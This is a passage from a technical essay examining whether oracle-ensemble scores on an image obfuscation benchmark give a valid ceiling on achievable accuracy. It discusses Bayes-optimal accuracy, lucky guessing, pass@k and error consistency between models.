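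Even as a lower bound, 80.36% is barely above the target of 80%. A system that succeeded only on source images that the two models cover would have to get 99.6% of those right. Real systems are rarely that reliable on hard images, so a new one would probably also have to get some of the images that both models missed right. The five-model pool, at 86.89%, lowers the requirement to about 92%, but relying on it means trusting the correct answers of three more models.

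### Pictures that leave the class open

Recognisable images still have to be images that one system can answer, which is the second premise. The right test for it is Bayes-optimal accuracy, the best score possible given what the pixels reveal. Imagine a system with complete knowledge of how often each class produces each possible picture. For a picture x, it gives the class y with the highest probability P(y | x), and its accuracy is

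average over x of [ max over y of P(y | x) ].

To match the benchmark, the probabilities have to treat the 16 classes as equally common. Even this system makes errors wherever the same pixels could belong to more than one class. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this Bayes noise and separates it from approximation error, which arises when a trained model gets an answer wrong that the input makes clear. Bayes noise threatens the second premise, while approximation error bears on the third, which concerns what developers can realistically build. (The paper has an "oracle bound" too, but it applies to classifiers that may decline to answer.)

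Suppose an obfuscation turns cars and trucks into the same grey blur, and half of the identical-looking copies are cars and half are trucks. If one ensemble member always answers "car" and another always answers "truck", then for each copy one of them is right, so the oracle score is 100%. A single system receives the same pixels each time, so it is right on half of the copies whichever answer it gives, and choosing at random gives the same result on average. No single system can exceed 50%, whatever its size or training.

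The strict three-copy rule does not prevent this. If all three obfuscations produce such blurs, the model that always answers "car" is right on all three copies of every car, and the model that always answers "truck" is right on all three copies of every truck. The one-member oracle score is therefore 100% as well. Similarly, 16 models that each always answer with a different class would have an oracle score of 100% on a benchmark of blank images, where a single system would get 6.25%.

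Nobody would put constant models into a pool, but milder versions of the problem are plausible. The benchmark's car class includes station wagons, and its class for vans and trucks includes minivans. On a badly obscured copy, two models might both recognise a family vehicle, but one might favour the car class and the other the van and truck class. Although both would be responding to something real in the copy, the oracle would still credit the pool with higher accuracy than any single system could get.

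Probably no two copies in the test set are identical pixel for pixel, and the labels of ImageNet's validation photographs are available. A program that stored the answer to each of the 31,050 copies would therefore score 100% without recognising anything. A useful ceiling has to exclude such a program, so it should be a limit on the expected score on new photographs with the same obfuscations, where a system can rely only on what pictures of that appearance usually show.

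Whether the second premise is true depends on what "shows its class" means. If a copy shows its class only when its pixels determine the class, the premise is true, because a Bayes-optimal system gets all such copies right. But a correct answer from one model is then weak evidence that a copy shows its class, since models are sometimes right about copies whose pixels don't determine it. If a copy needs only some visible evidence for its class, a correct answer is better evidence that the copy shows its class, but the second premise is false, as the grey vehicles show. The argument needs one meaning that makes both premises true, and neither meaning does so without further evidence.

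Kuncheva's theoretical study avoids this difficulty by how it defines an error. In Termenón's account of the assumptions, one of the two classes is more probable at the given input, and a member errs if it picks the other. Members therefore get credit for the Bayes-optimal answer, whatever an example's label is. On the obfuscation benchmark, members get credit for matching the label, so an oracle score can exceed Bayes-optimal accuracy, as it does with the cars and trucks. It can also fall below that accuracy, as in the example where only the average gives "cat".

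The ceiling on the worst-case score for new photographs can't exceed the lowest of the three obfuscations' Bayes-optimal accuracies, so a single ambiguous obfuscation can lower it. If one in ten PerspectiveComposition copies were equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the ceiling would be at most 95%, however clear the other two obfuscations were.

This objection doesn't affect most of the oracle score for ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14, because per-obfuscation choice already reaches 69.82% with the same two models and barely uses the labels. The remaining 10.5 or so points depend on the second premise. If half of those points came from even toss-ups, a system could win them only by losing as many elsewhere, and it would get at most about 75% from the source images that the pair covers. The oracle scores can't show how many of the points came from toss-ups, because the table of right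 and wrong answers records a 1 both for a toss-up that CLIP happened to get right and for a boat that it clearly recognised.

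## Correct answers that come from guessing

The argument for a high ceiling assumes that if some model answers a copy correctly, the copy still shows its class. But the benchmark has only 16 classes, so a program that picks one at random is right on one copy in 16. Lucky guesses add little to a single model's accuracy but can add a lot to an oracle's, because the oracle counts a copy as correct if any of its models gets it right.

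### What blind guessers would score

Suppose a pool has K members, and each of them picks one of the 16 classes at random, independently for every copy. A member is wrong on a given copy with probability 15/16, so all K are wrong with probability (15/16)^K. The per-copy oracle needs at least one right answer on each of the three copies, which gives an expected score of

(1 − (15/16)^K)³.

The one-member oracle needs a single member to be right on all three copies. For any one guesser the chance of that is 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/16, or 1/4096, so the expected score is

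1 − (1 − 1/4096)^K.

| Pool size K | At least one right on a single copy | Per-copy oracle | One-member oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 0.18% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 2.1% | 0.12% |
| 38 | 91.4% | 76% | 0.9% |

Under the per-copy oracle, 41 blind guessers would be enough to exceed 80%, and 64 would exceed the full pool's score of 95.12%. These calculations quantify the worry that Stimberg and colleagues raised about random models. They concern hypothetical guessers and are not findings about the 38 real models, which clearly do much more than guess.

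As more models are added, a credit quickly becomes weaker evidence that a copy is recognisable. Suppose half the copies in a batch are recognisable, so every model gets them right, and the other half are hopeless, so every model guesses. If a single model answers a copy correctly, the probability that the copy is recognisable is 94%. If at least one of five models is right, the probability is 78%. With 38 models it is 52%, barely above the 50% we started with.

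All of this assumes that members guess independently, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. In each of the following three pools of 16 members, every member is right on one copy in 16 on average, with the classes weighted equally.

| How the 16 members answer | Per-copy oracle | One-member oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All give the same random answer to each copy | 0.02% | 0.02% |
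| Each guesses independently | 27% | 0.4% |
| Each always names a different class | 100% | 100% |

The constant classifiers in the last row would score 100% even on blank images. The one-member oracle filters out guesses that vary from copy to copy, but not guesses that stay the same.

Real classifiers may well default to a particular class when they can't recognise a picture, since they have to put it in some class. Suppose each of K models has such a fallback class, chosen independently and uniformly from the 16 classes. A source image with three unrecognisable copies then gets credit under both oracles whenever its class is at least one model's fallback, which has probability 1 − (15/16)^K, or 91% for 38 models. If all the models share one fallback, the probability is 1/16 however many models there are. The published accuracies don't show which classes the models fall back on.

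### Small pools and informed guesses

The tiny scores for pools of two and five somewhat understate the effect of guessing, because few source images require guessing on all three copies. When ViT-B8 fails on a source image, it misses about 1.4 of the three copies on average. If a pool's members solve two copies and guess the third, the chance of credit is the single-copy figure, which is 12% for two members, 28% for five and 91% for 38. The one-member oracle gives the same figures if every member solves the two easy copies.

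We can check the published scores by supposing that blind guessers replaced the models added at each step. Under the per-copy oracle, m guessers recover a missed source image with probability 1 − (15/16)^m if the earlier pool missed only one of its copies, and with the cube of that probability if it missed all three. These two cases give the upper and lower limits of the average gain.

| Models added | Source images missed before | Published gain | Average gain from as many guessers |
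| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT L14, to ViT-B8 | 38.1% | 18.5 points | at most 2.4 points |
| The other three family-best models | 19.64% | 6.5 points | 0.1 to 3.5 points |
| The remaining 33 models | 13.11% | 8.2 points | 9.0 to 11.6 points |

Blind guessing could explain at most about an eighth of what CLIP added. But 33 guessers would on average have raised the score by more than the remaining 33 real models did. This doesn't show that those models were guessing. They probably recognised some of the pictures, and their errors probably overlap more than those of independent guessers, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky hit. It does mean that the rise from 86.89% to 95.12% is no evidence that more source images are recognisable. (If the published figures come from the one-member oracle, guessers might have added as little as 0.1 points at the last step, and the rise would be harder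 to dismiss.)

The 80% target depends mainly on ViT-B8 and CLIP. For those two models, the main concern is guessing between the few classes that a damaged picture leaves plausible, rather than blind guessing among all 16. If only car and van remain plausible, for example, and each model picks one at random, at least one model is right 75% of the time. With five models, the figure is 97%.

ViT-B8 misses about 53 copies per 100 source images, spread over 38 of those images. If CLIP had answered those copies by flipping a coin between the right class and one wrong class, it would have added between 15 and 16 points, most of the 18.5 points it did add.

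Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because every model has the same 50% chance on a true toss-up, so toss-ups give no model a lasting lead. CLIP's clear lead on PerspectiveComposition therefore means that it recognises pictures there that ViT-B8 doesn't. This argument doesn't rule out luck for the credits CLIP earns on the other two obfuscations, where it is the weaker model, or for ViT-B8's extra credits on PerspectiveComposition.

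### Answers taken from the background

A model can also get the right answer from the background, without seeing the object. Boats are usually on water, so if an obfuscation wipes out the boat but leaves a stretch of blue, a model that associates blue with boats would be right more often than chance.

Stimberg and colleagues cite two datasets, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, whose makers placed objects on different backgrounds to test whether models rely on the background. For their own benchmark, they made sure the photographs they pasted in or laid over the pictures contained nothing from the 16 classes. This keeps the added photographs from supplying a false object, but the source image's own background can remain in the copy. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP needs some background and struggles with a tightly cropped object, so its correct answers seem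 the natural ones to check for guessing from the background. Stimberg and colleagues don't report a test with the objects painted out.

Whether background cues are a problem depends on what the oracle score is for. Counting a correct answer that relies partly on the water around a boat is legitimate if the score only estimates the highest accuracy a system could reach, but misleading if it is supposed to show that the obfuscated boat is still visible. Such cues would also be of little use in moderation, because a filter that had learned the usual setting of forbidden pictures would miss the same content in a different setting.

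### Lucky runs of randomised solvers

Researchers who study algorithms for hard search problems use a similar oracle, called the virtual best solver. A typical problem is satisfiability, where a solver must find true and false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or show that there are none. Different solvers do well on different kinds of formula. The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that uses the best solver for each formula, and researchers treat its running time as a limit on what a real program that chooses among the solvers could achieve. They usually calculate this time by running every solver once on each formula and taking the shortest time.

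Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, showed that this calculation is too optimistic when solvers make random choices. Their example is a portfolio of identical copies of one solver. Choosing between the copies can't help, so a sound measure should show no gain. But if the running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the shortest of n independent runs has a mean of 700/n seconds. A portfolio of 20 copies then seems to need only 35 seconds, purely because the calculation uses the fastest run, which is known only afterwards.

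They then measured the effect on 21 randomised solvers from the satisfiability competitions of 2007 to 2014. They ran each solver 50 times on each of 50 formulas, chosen randomly from the competitions' "random" track, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run. For each formula, their corrected version picks the solver with the best average over all its runs and scores that solver's typical performance. The score is the average running time, with each failed run counted as 50,000 seconds.

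| Measure | Average time (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| Single best solver | 21,350 |
| Virtual best solver, corrected | 8,367 |
| Virtual best solver, usual calculation | 5,961 |

Roughly 15% of the advantage over the single best solver was an artefact, and the rest remained after the correction. The bias grew with the number of solvers in the portfolio and shrank as the team averaged over more runs. Cameron and colleagues concluded that existing selectors were closer to the best possible performance than people had thought, because part of the remaining gap wasn't real.

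Unlike these solvers, a trained image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, and Cameron and colleagues expected deterministic solvers to add very little bias. But a classifier can still be right about an unclear copy by luck, and the oracle counts that single outcome as an ability. The luck can come from training, since the same design trained from a different random start might have given another answer. It can also come from the choice of photographs, since a model that happened to be right on one grey blur may be wrong on the next.

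### Many tries by the same model

An oracle can be built from a single model. Taesiri and colleagues gave each of six classifiers 324 tries at every picture by cropping it at nine positions and 36 scales, and counted the picture as correct if the classifier was right on at least one crop. They measured this "upper-bound accuracy" on ordinary ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on several harder sets, including ImageNet-A, which has 200 classes and consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

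| Classifier | ImageNet, one crop | ImageNet, any of 324 | ImageNet-A, one crop | ImageNet-A, any of 324 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 90.03% | 1.75% | 42.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 96.78% | 0.21% | 66.68% |
| CLIP ViT L14 | 75.03% | 96.78% | 71.28% | 98.45% |
| Random guessing | – | 32.4% | – | 100% |

With the right crop, AlexNet, a 2012 model, labels 90% of ImageNet correctly. A vision transformer got the highest score, 98.91%, using a more generous set of labels. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in image classification since AlexNet may have come from better zooming.

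The paper reports a guessing baseline next to these scores. The baseline is the number of tries divided by the number of classes, capped at 100%, which assumes that no guess is repeated. With independent guesses, it would be about 28% on ImageNet and 80% on ImageNet-A. Every classifier scores far above both versions of the baseline on ImageNet, but all five classifiers trained on ImageNet score below both on ImageNet-A. This doesn't mean they are worse than guessing, because a classifier tends to give the same answers for crops of the same photograph and so makes far fewer than 324 different guesses. But since guessing can score so high on ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's rise from 0.21% to 66.68% is poor evidence that it can recognise two thirds of these objects when they are framed well.

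Taesiri and colleagues also repeated the test with only the 36 most useful crops. AlexNet still reached 85.19% on ImageNet, against a baseline of 3.6%, and they took this to show that random tries don't explain the result. It rules out blind guessing but not informed guessing, because a classifier that can't distinguish five similar breeds of dog might predict each of them for at least one of the 36 crops. Their practical method, which adapts a model to random zooms of each picture without seeing the label, raised a ResNet-50 only from 76.13% to 77.50%.

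Failure on all 324 crops is also weak evidence that an image can't be classified. *ImageNet-Hard* presents a dataset of images that CLIP misclassified on every crop, excluding those with doubtful labels. A classifier that works at higher resolution gets 39% of them right.

Language models give the clearest picture of what happens as the number of tries grows. Researchers sample k answers to each problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one is right. If the model answers problem i correctly with probability pᵢ on each try, then

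pass@k = average over i of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k ].

A problem that the model gets right once in 100 tries contributes 0.01 to pass@1 and 0.92 to pass@256. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of getting right.

When a question has few possible answers, even a few tries noticeably raise the chance that at least one is right. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, sampled six answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, to each of about 80,000 multiple-choice questions. A single answer was right 74.0% of the time, the most common answer was right 75.8% of the time, and at least one of the six was right 88.0% of the time. Six blind guesses at a question with four options include the right one 82% of the time. Having the model answer the original question and five rewordings made its answers more varied,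 which raised the oracle score (at least one right) to 91.6%. It also made the model less reliable, as the share of questions with all six answers right fell from 58.1% to 47.4%.

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret results at large k for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. This training usually raises pass@1, but at large k the original model often scores higher than the trained one. Some researchers concluded that the original could solve more problems and that training had narrowed its abilities.

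Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that pass@k at large k mixes ability with chance. On one set of probability problems, their original model reached 100% after 8,192 tries, but the answers in the test set took only 30 different values. Random guesses from those 30 values would include at least one right answer in 100 tries with probability 97%. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the answers are right. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the original model was right on at least 20% of its tries for 14.9% of problems, and on at least 80% of its tries for only 1.1%. For the best trained model, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

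Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 38, about 98% of the weight is on values of τ below 10%. A pool of 38 different classifiers isn't the same as 38 samples from one model, but its oracle score also leans towards answers that hardly any member gives.

Another response is to check how the model reached its answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer only if it is correct and a second language model approves the written reasoning. On this measure, the trained model beat the original at every k up to 1,024, which suggests that many of the original's correct answers at large k came from faulty reasoning.

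That conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) introduced controlled errors into 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the intact solutions, 92% of those with a wrong number inserted in the middle, and 71% of those whose final answer had been replaced with a wrong one. Two larger judges caught most wrong final answers but also missed the wrong numbers in the middle. Luck is therefore hard to separate from ability even when a model writes out its reasoning, and the classifiers in the obfuscation benchmark give only probabilities.

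### Controls for luck

The easiest control is to calculate the oracle score against shuffled labels. The models' answers stay the same, but each source image gets the label of another one, chosen at random. Any remaining credit is unrelated to what the picture shows. With the per-copy oracle, the shuffled score is on average the number of classes that the pool names on all three copies of a source image, divided by 16. It can't exceed 12.5% for a pool of two or about 31% for a pool of five. Sixteen constant classifiers, one for each class, would still score 100%, which would show that their correct answers came from guessing.

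A pool with a low shuffled score could still get some correct answers by guessing. All members name the same class on easy copies, which keeps the average score low even if they name ten different classes on the hard ones. A stricter test would use only the source images that ViT-B8 misses and score each one with CLIP's answers to another. If CLIP still recovered many of them, the cause would be its tendency to fall back on certain answers. Neither test detects a random choice between car and van or an answer based on the background, because those answers depend on the picture and shuffling removes that connection.

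Requiring two members to be right on each copy is stricter. For 38 blind guessers, it lowers the expected per-copy oracle score from 76% to 34%, and requiring three lowers it to 8%. For sixteen constant classifiers, requiring two lowers the score from 100% to zero. But the rule also discards real successes that only one model achieves. If the pool were just ViT-B8 and CLIP, both would have to be right on every copy. Based on the published scores, the share of cases where they are is between 37% and 55.5%, which is below ViT-B8's score alone. The rule therefore makes sense only for larger pools, and the two members should still come from different families, since closely related models may make the same lucky guesses.

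Retraining the same model with new random seeds would test whether a success is repeatable. A model that recognises a boat should do so after nearly every retraining, whereas a blind guess would be right about one time in 16 and a toss-up between two answers about half the time. Researchers could then apply the correction of Cameron and colleagues, and let the oracle choose the design with the best average on each copy instead of the luckiest model. They could also pool the retrained versions of one design to see how much an oracle gains from random variation in training alone. Some of that gain may be real, because two versions can learn slightly different things.

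Retraining a model like CLIP takes a lot of compute. A substitute that needs less would be to obfuscate the same photographs again, since the obfuscations already randomise settings such as pattern and colour. Only people with the unreleased obfuscation code could do this exactly, and a new pattern might also make a picture easier or harder to recognise.

The last control is to plot the score against pool size. Suppose a pool recognises 80% of source images and guesses blindly on every copy of the rest. Its per-copy oracle score would be 80.0% with two members, 80.4% with five and 95.3% with 38. The score for 38 members nearly matches the published 95.12%, but the published score for five models is 86.89%, so this simple assumption doesn't fit the published results. A full curve would average the score over many random pools of each size. A second curve for added guessers would show where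 luck could explain the rise.

Language-model researchers give similar advice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256, because the score for one try and the score for many can move in opposite directions. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. The limit of 32 doesn't carry over to image classifiers with 16 possible answers, where repeated random guesses are likely to include the right answer much sooner than on most mathematics problems.

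Of these controls, Stimberg and colleagues report only part of the curve, with oracle scores for pools of 2, 5 and 38 models. They trained five identical models with different seeds in some experiments, but used them for error bars on single-model scores, not to test the oracle. They report no oracle score with shuffled labels or with a requirement that two members agree. Computing either would require only the class each model chose for each copy, which other researchers could obtain by running the public models on the released images.

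## Errors that the models share

ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14 together miss 19.64% of the source images. Calling 80.36% a ceiling relies on the fourth premise, that each of those images has at least one unrecognizable copy. But two models can miss a copy that still shows its class because they have the same weakness. The more weaknesses a pool's models share, the further its oracle score can fall below the true ceiling.

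### How overlap sets the oracle score

Take two models that correctly answer a share p and a share q of the copies of one obfuscation. The oracle loses a copy only when both models are wrong, so its score is 100% minus the share of shared errors. That share is largest when the weaker model fails wherever the stronger one does, and smallest when the two sets of errors overlap as little as possible. So

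max(p, q) ≤ oracle score ≤ min(1, p + q).

If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on (1 − p)(1 − q) of the copies, and the oracle score is p + q − pq. Here is what this means for two models that are each 80% accurate:

| Errors of the two models | Copies that both miss | Oracle score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 20% | 80% |
| Independent | 4% | 96% |
| Never on the same copy | 0% | 100% |

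All three rows could describe the same set of copies, but under the fourth premise, the first pair of models would imply that a fifth of the copies are unrecognizable, and the last pair would imply that none are. The difference grows with the number of models. Five independent models with 80% accuracy would all miss about one copy in 3,000, while five models with identical errors would all miss one in five.

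### Measuring the overlap

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between raters, to the record of which items each model got right:

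κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) is the share we expect from independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Suppose A and B are each right on 80 of 100 copies. Both are right on 72, both are wrong on 12, and they split on the other 16. Then c_obs is 0.84, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The oracle score is 88%, exactly halfway between the 80% of identical errors and the 96% of independent ones. This always works for equally accurate models. Rearranging the definition gives

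oracle score = p + q − pq − κ(p + q − 2pq)/2,

and when p = q, the oracle's gain over a single model is (1 − κ) times what independent errors would give. At a κ of 0.7, 70% of the potential gain is gone.

The same arithmetic gives a rough range for κ between ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14. If 80.36% is a per-copy score, every missed source image has at least one shared error, so there are at least 19.64 shared errors per 100 source images, compared with about 11.3 if the errors were independent. On each obfuscation, the shared errors also can't outnumber the more accurate model's errors. Together, these limits put the pair's average κ over the three obfuscations between roughly 0.15 and 0.6, and the published scores don't narrow the range further.

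### Photographs that every model gets wrong

Geirhos and colleagues compared how 16 convolutional networks and ten people sorted altered pictures into 16 broad categories, a task much like the one in the obfuscation benchmark. The pictures were outline drawings, black silhouettes, or images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, pairs of networks agreed more closely than pairs of people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Geirhos and colleagues noted that this matters for ensembles, which benefit from members with independent errors.

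The networks' errors had much less in common with people's. On the drawings and the mixed pictures, κ between networks and people was close to zero. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time, against 54% for the average network. People could therefore recognise many pictures that the typical network got wrong. The difference persists in newer models, since *LAION-C* reports κ values between 0 and 0.4 for people and a set of models that includes much stronger ones.

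Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, studied whole pools of models on the 50,000 unaltered validation photographs of ImageNet, which cover all 1,000 classes. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, changing one thing at a time, such as the learning rate, the order of the training images or the architecture. The variants' accuracies ranged from 65.9% to 71.5%. κ was around 0.7 whatever they changed, and changing the architecture affected it hardly more than small random variations in the hardware's calculations did.

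All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the photographs, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%, or about 7,150 photographs. If the networks had erred independently and the photographs had been equally hard, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8%, and there would most likely have been no photograph that all 13 missed.

The team then assembled 11 models that were as different as they could find, including a vision transformer, CLIP, a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, and one that sees only small patches of the picture. The shares barely moved, to 46.0% and 11.5%. (The paper defines these shares in two ways, once as all models agreeing and once as all except one, so the second pool's oracle score is either 88.5% or somewhat higher.)

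These were ordinary photographs that nobody had obfuscated, so they are a good test of the fourth premise. The 13 networks have an oracle score of 85.7%, because they all missed the same 14.3% of the photographs. If that score were a ceiling, no system could do better on ImageNet. But Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, quote an accuracy of 90.45% for ViT-G/14, a far larger vision transformer trained on far more data. ViT-G/14 must have been right on at least 33% of the photographs that all 13 networks had missed. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general rule, since ViT-G/14 beat the oracle score by nearly five points within the same year.

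Some of the other missed photographs probably have a problem that no model could fix. ImageNet allows one label per photograph, and a picture of a desk with a dozen objects on it has many defensible answers. Meding and colleagues asked eight people about 300 of the photographs. The networks' average accuracy was 64% where people saw a clear main category and 37% where they saw none. Accuracy was also much lower for objects shown in a very odd way. Outright label errors explained only a small part of the photographs that every network missed.

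The obfuscation benchmark avoids much of this trouble by using 16 broad classes. ViT-B8 correctly classifies 99.1% of the benchmark's unaltered images, so most of the errors on the obfuscated copies must come from the obfuscations, some of which make the object unrecognisable. The share of recognisable pictures among the missed ones can't be inferred from the ImageNet result, and could be much lower than on ImageNet, or higher.

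Meding and colleagues think the overlap comes mainly from the images, because a dataset of very easy and very hard images forces all models into similar results. When they removed the images that all models got right or all got wrong, κ dropped sharply, often to near zero. Part of that drop comes from the filtering itself, since removing images on which all models agree removes agreement. With only two models, nothing but disagreement would remain. With more models, as they point out, any two could still agree on the remaining images, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it the filtering alone would cause.

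How to interpret the oracle score depends heavily on why a picture is hard for every model. Future models will also get a destroyed picture wrong, but a picture that is merely unlike anything in the training data may be answered correctly by a model trained on different data. Both kinds of picture produce the same row of zeros in the table of right and wrong answers.

### Models with different training

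The 13 networks had all learned from the same photographs by the same method. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues asked whether the overlap would shrink if the training differed more. They compared a ResNet-50 with other models from a collection of 82, grouped by how far their training departed from it:

1. the same model with a new random start;
2. different training settings;
3. a different architecture;
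4. a different training objective on the same data;
5. a different and much larger dataset.

For most comparisons, the study used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in overall accuracy would have little effect on the result. It measured d, the share of images that exactly one model of a pair gets right. If the two models have accuracies p and q, the pair's oracle score is (p + q + d)/2, so with accuracy held nearly constant, any rise in d raises the oracle score by half as much.

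The models' errors overlapped less as their training diverged, and overlapped least when both the objective and the data differed. ALIGN, which like CLIP learned from images paired with text, differed most from the ResNet-50. The two scored 75.5% and 76.5% alone, and combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that weaker models could help if their training differed enough. They started with a BiT model at 82.9% accuracy and reached 86.7% by adding only models below 78%.

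A small CLIP model did better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects, but models that differed only in architecture showed no such pattern. This may be why CLIP ViT L14 did so much worse when Stimberg and colleagues stopped weighting classes equally, which let dogs and birds dominate the test. It also means that the models in a pool of ViT-B8 and CLIP can have complementary strengths that are not due to chance.

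Apart from CLIP, the models in the pool are much more alike. Of the five family-best models, ViT-B8, ConvNext-XLarge and BiT-M were all trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual ImageNet is drawn, and Inception ResNet V2 was trained on the usual ImageNet. Only CLIP differs in both training data and objective. The findings of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest that CLIP should add the most to ViT-B8 and the others much less. The published gains of 18.5 points for CLIP and 6.5 for the other three together are consistent with this, although the order in which the models were added to the pool also favours CLIP.

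Thirty-three of the 38 models in the pool are conventional classifiers trained on some version of ImageNet, and the other five are CLIP models, so the pool has much less variety than its size suggests. If nearly all the models depend on a cue that ColorPatternOverlay removes, such as colour or fine texture, they may all fail on a copy that a model trained differently would get right.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

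These studies used models from 2021 or earlier, and a new pool would contain stronger ones. Stronger models can solve more copies, but if they also tend to fail on the same ones, the pool gains less from having several of them. There is evidence from language models that stronger models do tend to fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, analysed the answers of 130 language models to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, because models from one developer may be near copies. More accurate models made mistakes more similar to those of their peers, even after accounting for the similarity that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger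 in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make the models' mistakes more varied.

Their measure differs from error consistency in a way that matters for oracles. Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. Goel and colleagues count agreement only when two models favour the same option, and they use the probabilities that the models assign to each option. For a question x with options o, the observed agreement is

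average over x of [ sum over o of p₁(o) × p₂(o) ],

and they correct this for chance in the same way as κ. The chance level assumes that an independent model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose the earlier pair, with 80% accuracy and 12 shared errors in 100, answer questions with four options and always give full probability to one of them. The new measure is 0.54 if they choose the same wrong option on all 12 shared errors, and 0.19 if they never do. The oracle score is 88% in both cases, because a question counts as correct if either model answers it correctly. A rise in this measure can therefore mean that more errors fall on the same questions, that models pick the same wrong option more often, or both. Only the first lowers the oracle score. Goel and colleagues report similar trends with other measures, which makes it less likely that matching wrong answers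 explain the whole rise.

Goel and colleagues also used an oracle ensemble in another part of their paper, to estimate how accurate larger language models could become when trained on the answers of smaller ones. Averaged over 15 tasks, the small models were 79.2% accurate, and the large models reached 86.3% when trained on the true answers. At least one of the two models was right on 89.2% of the questions, which Goel and colleagues took as a new, higher estimate of the ceiling. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 97%. This estimate depends on the fourth premise as much as the obfuscation estimate does, and the premise is even less plausible here because a multiple-choice question that both models get wrong normally still has a correct answer that somebody can work out.

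The arithmetic of overlap applies unchanged to image models, as does the warning against treating a question that every model misses as unanswerable. The trend may not hold for image models, because language models from different developers learn from much the same web text, whereas an image pool can mix supervised classifiers with models that learned from captions. The 130 models are also well behind current ones, and they answered intact questions, while the benchmark uses deliberately damaged copies.

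If the trend does hold for image models, a pool of today's best would probably beat the 2023 pool, but with a smaller gain over its best member. That small gain would not by itself mean that the models were close to the ceiling. For two equally accurate models the gain is (1 − κ)p(1 − p), which shrinks as κ rises, whether or not the remaining copies are recognisable.

The wrong answers may help show whether a better model could classify the copy correctly. If strong models from different families all classify an obscured dog as a bear, something in the copy may be misleading them, and a better model might avoid the error. If their answers are scattered over many classes, the copy may contain little useful information. Neither sign is reliable, though, because the models may share a fallback class.

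### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Shared errors and lucky answers distort the oracle score in opposite ways. To put this exactly, imagine the best possible system, the one whose expected score is the ceiling. Let M be the points that it would win on source images that the pool misses, and let L be the points that it would lose on source images for which the pool gets credit. Then

ceiling = oracle score + M − L.

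The fourth premise amounts to M = 0, and the first two premises together amount to L = 0. Shared errors on recognisable copies increase M, and luck increases L.

Adding a member can only move source images from "missed" to "credited", so M can only fall and L can only rise. Small pools are therefore more prone to underestimate the ceiling and large ones to overestimate it. The two errors might cancel at some pool size, but the oracle scores can't be used to identify it. Choosing more varied members doesn't solve this, because variety helps a pool recognise more images and also make more distinct guesses.

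Error consistency (κ) can't distinguish ambiguous copies from clear ones that the models get wrong. Suppose that two models are both right on the same 60 of 100 copies. Of the other 40, each model is right on 20, including 10 that both get right. Each model is then 80% accurate, κ is 0.375 and the oracle score is 90%. If the 40 copies are even toss-ups between two classes, the best possible system also gets about half of them right, so the ceiling is about 80%. If the 40 copies are clear, but one model is bad at vehicles, the other is bad at animals and both are bad at odd angles, the ceiling is 100%. Both cases produce the same table of right and wrong answers, and therefore the same κ and oracle score.

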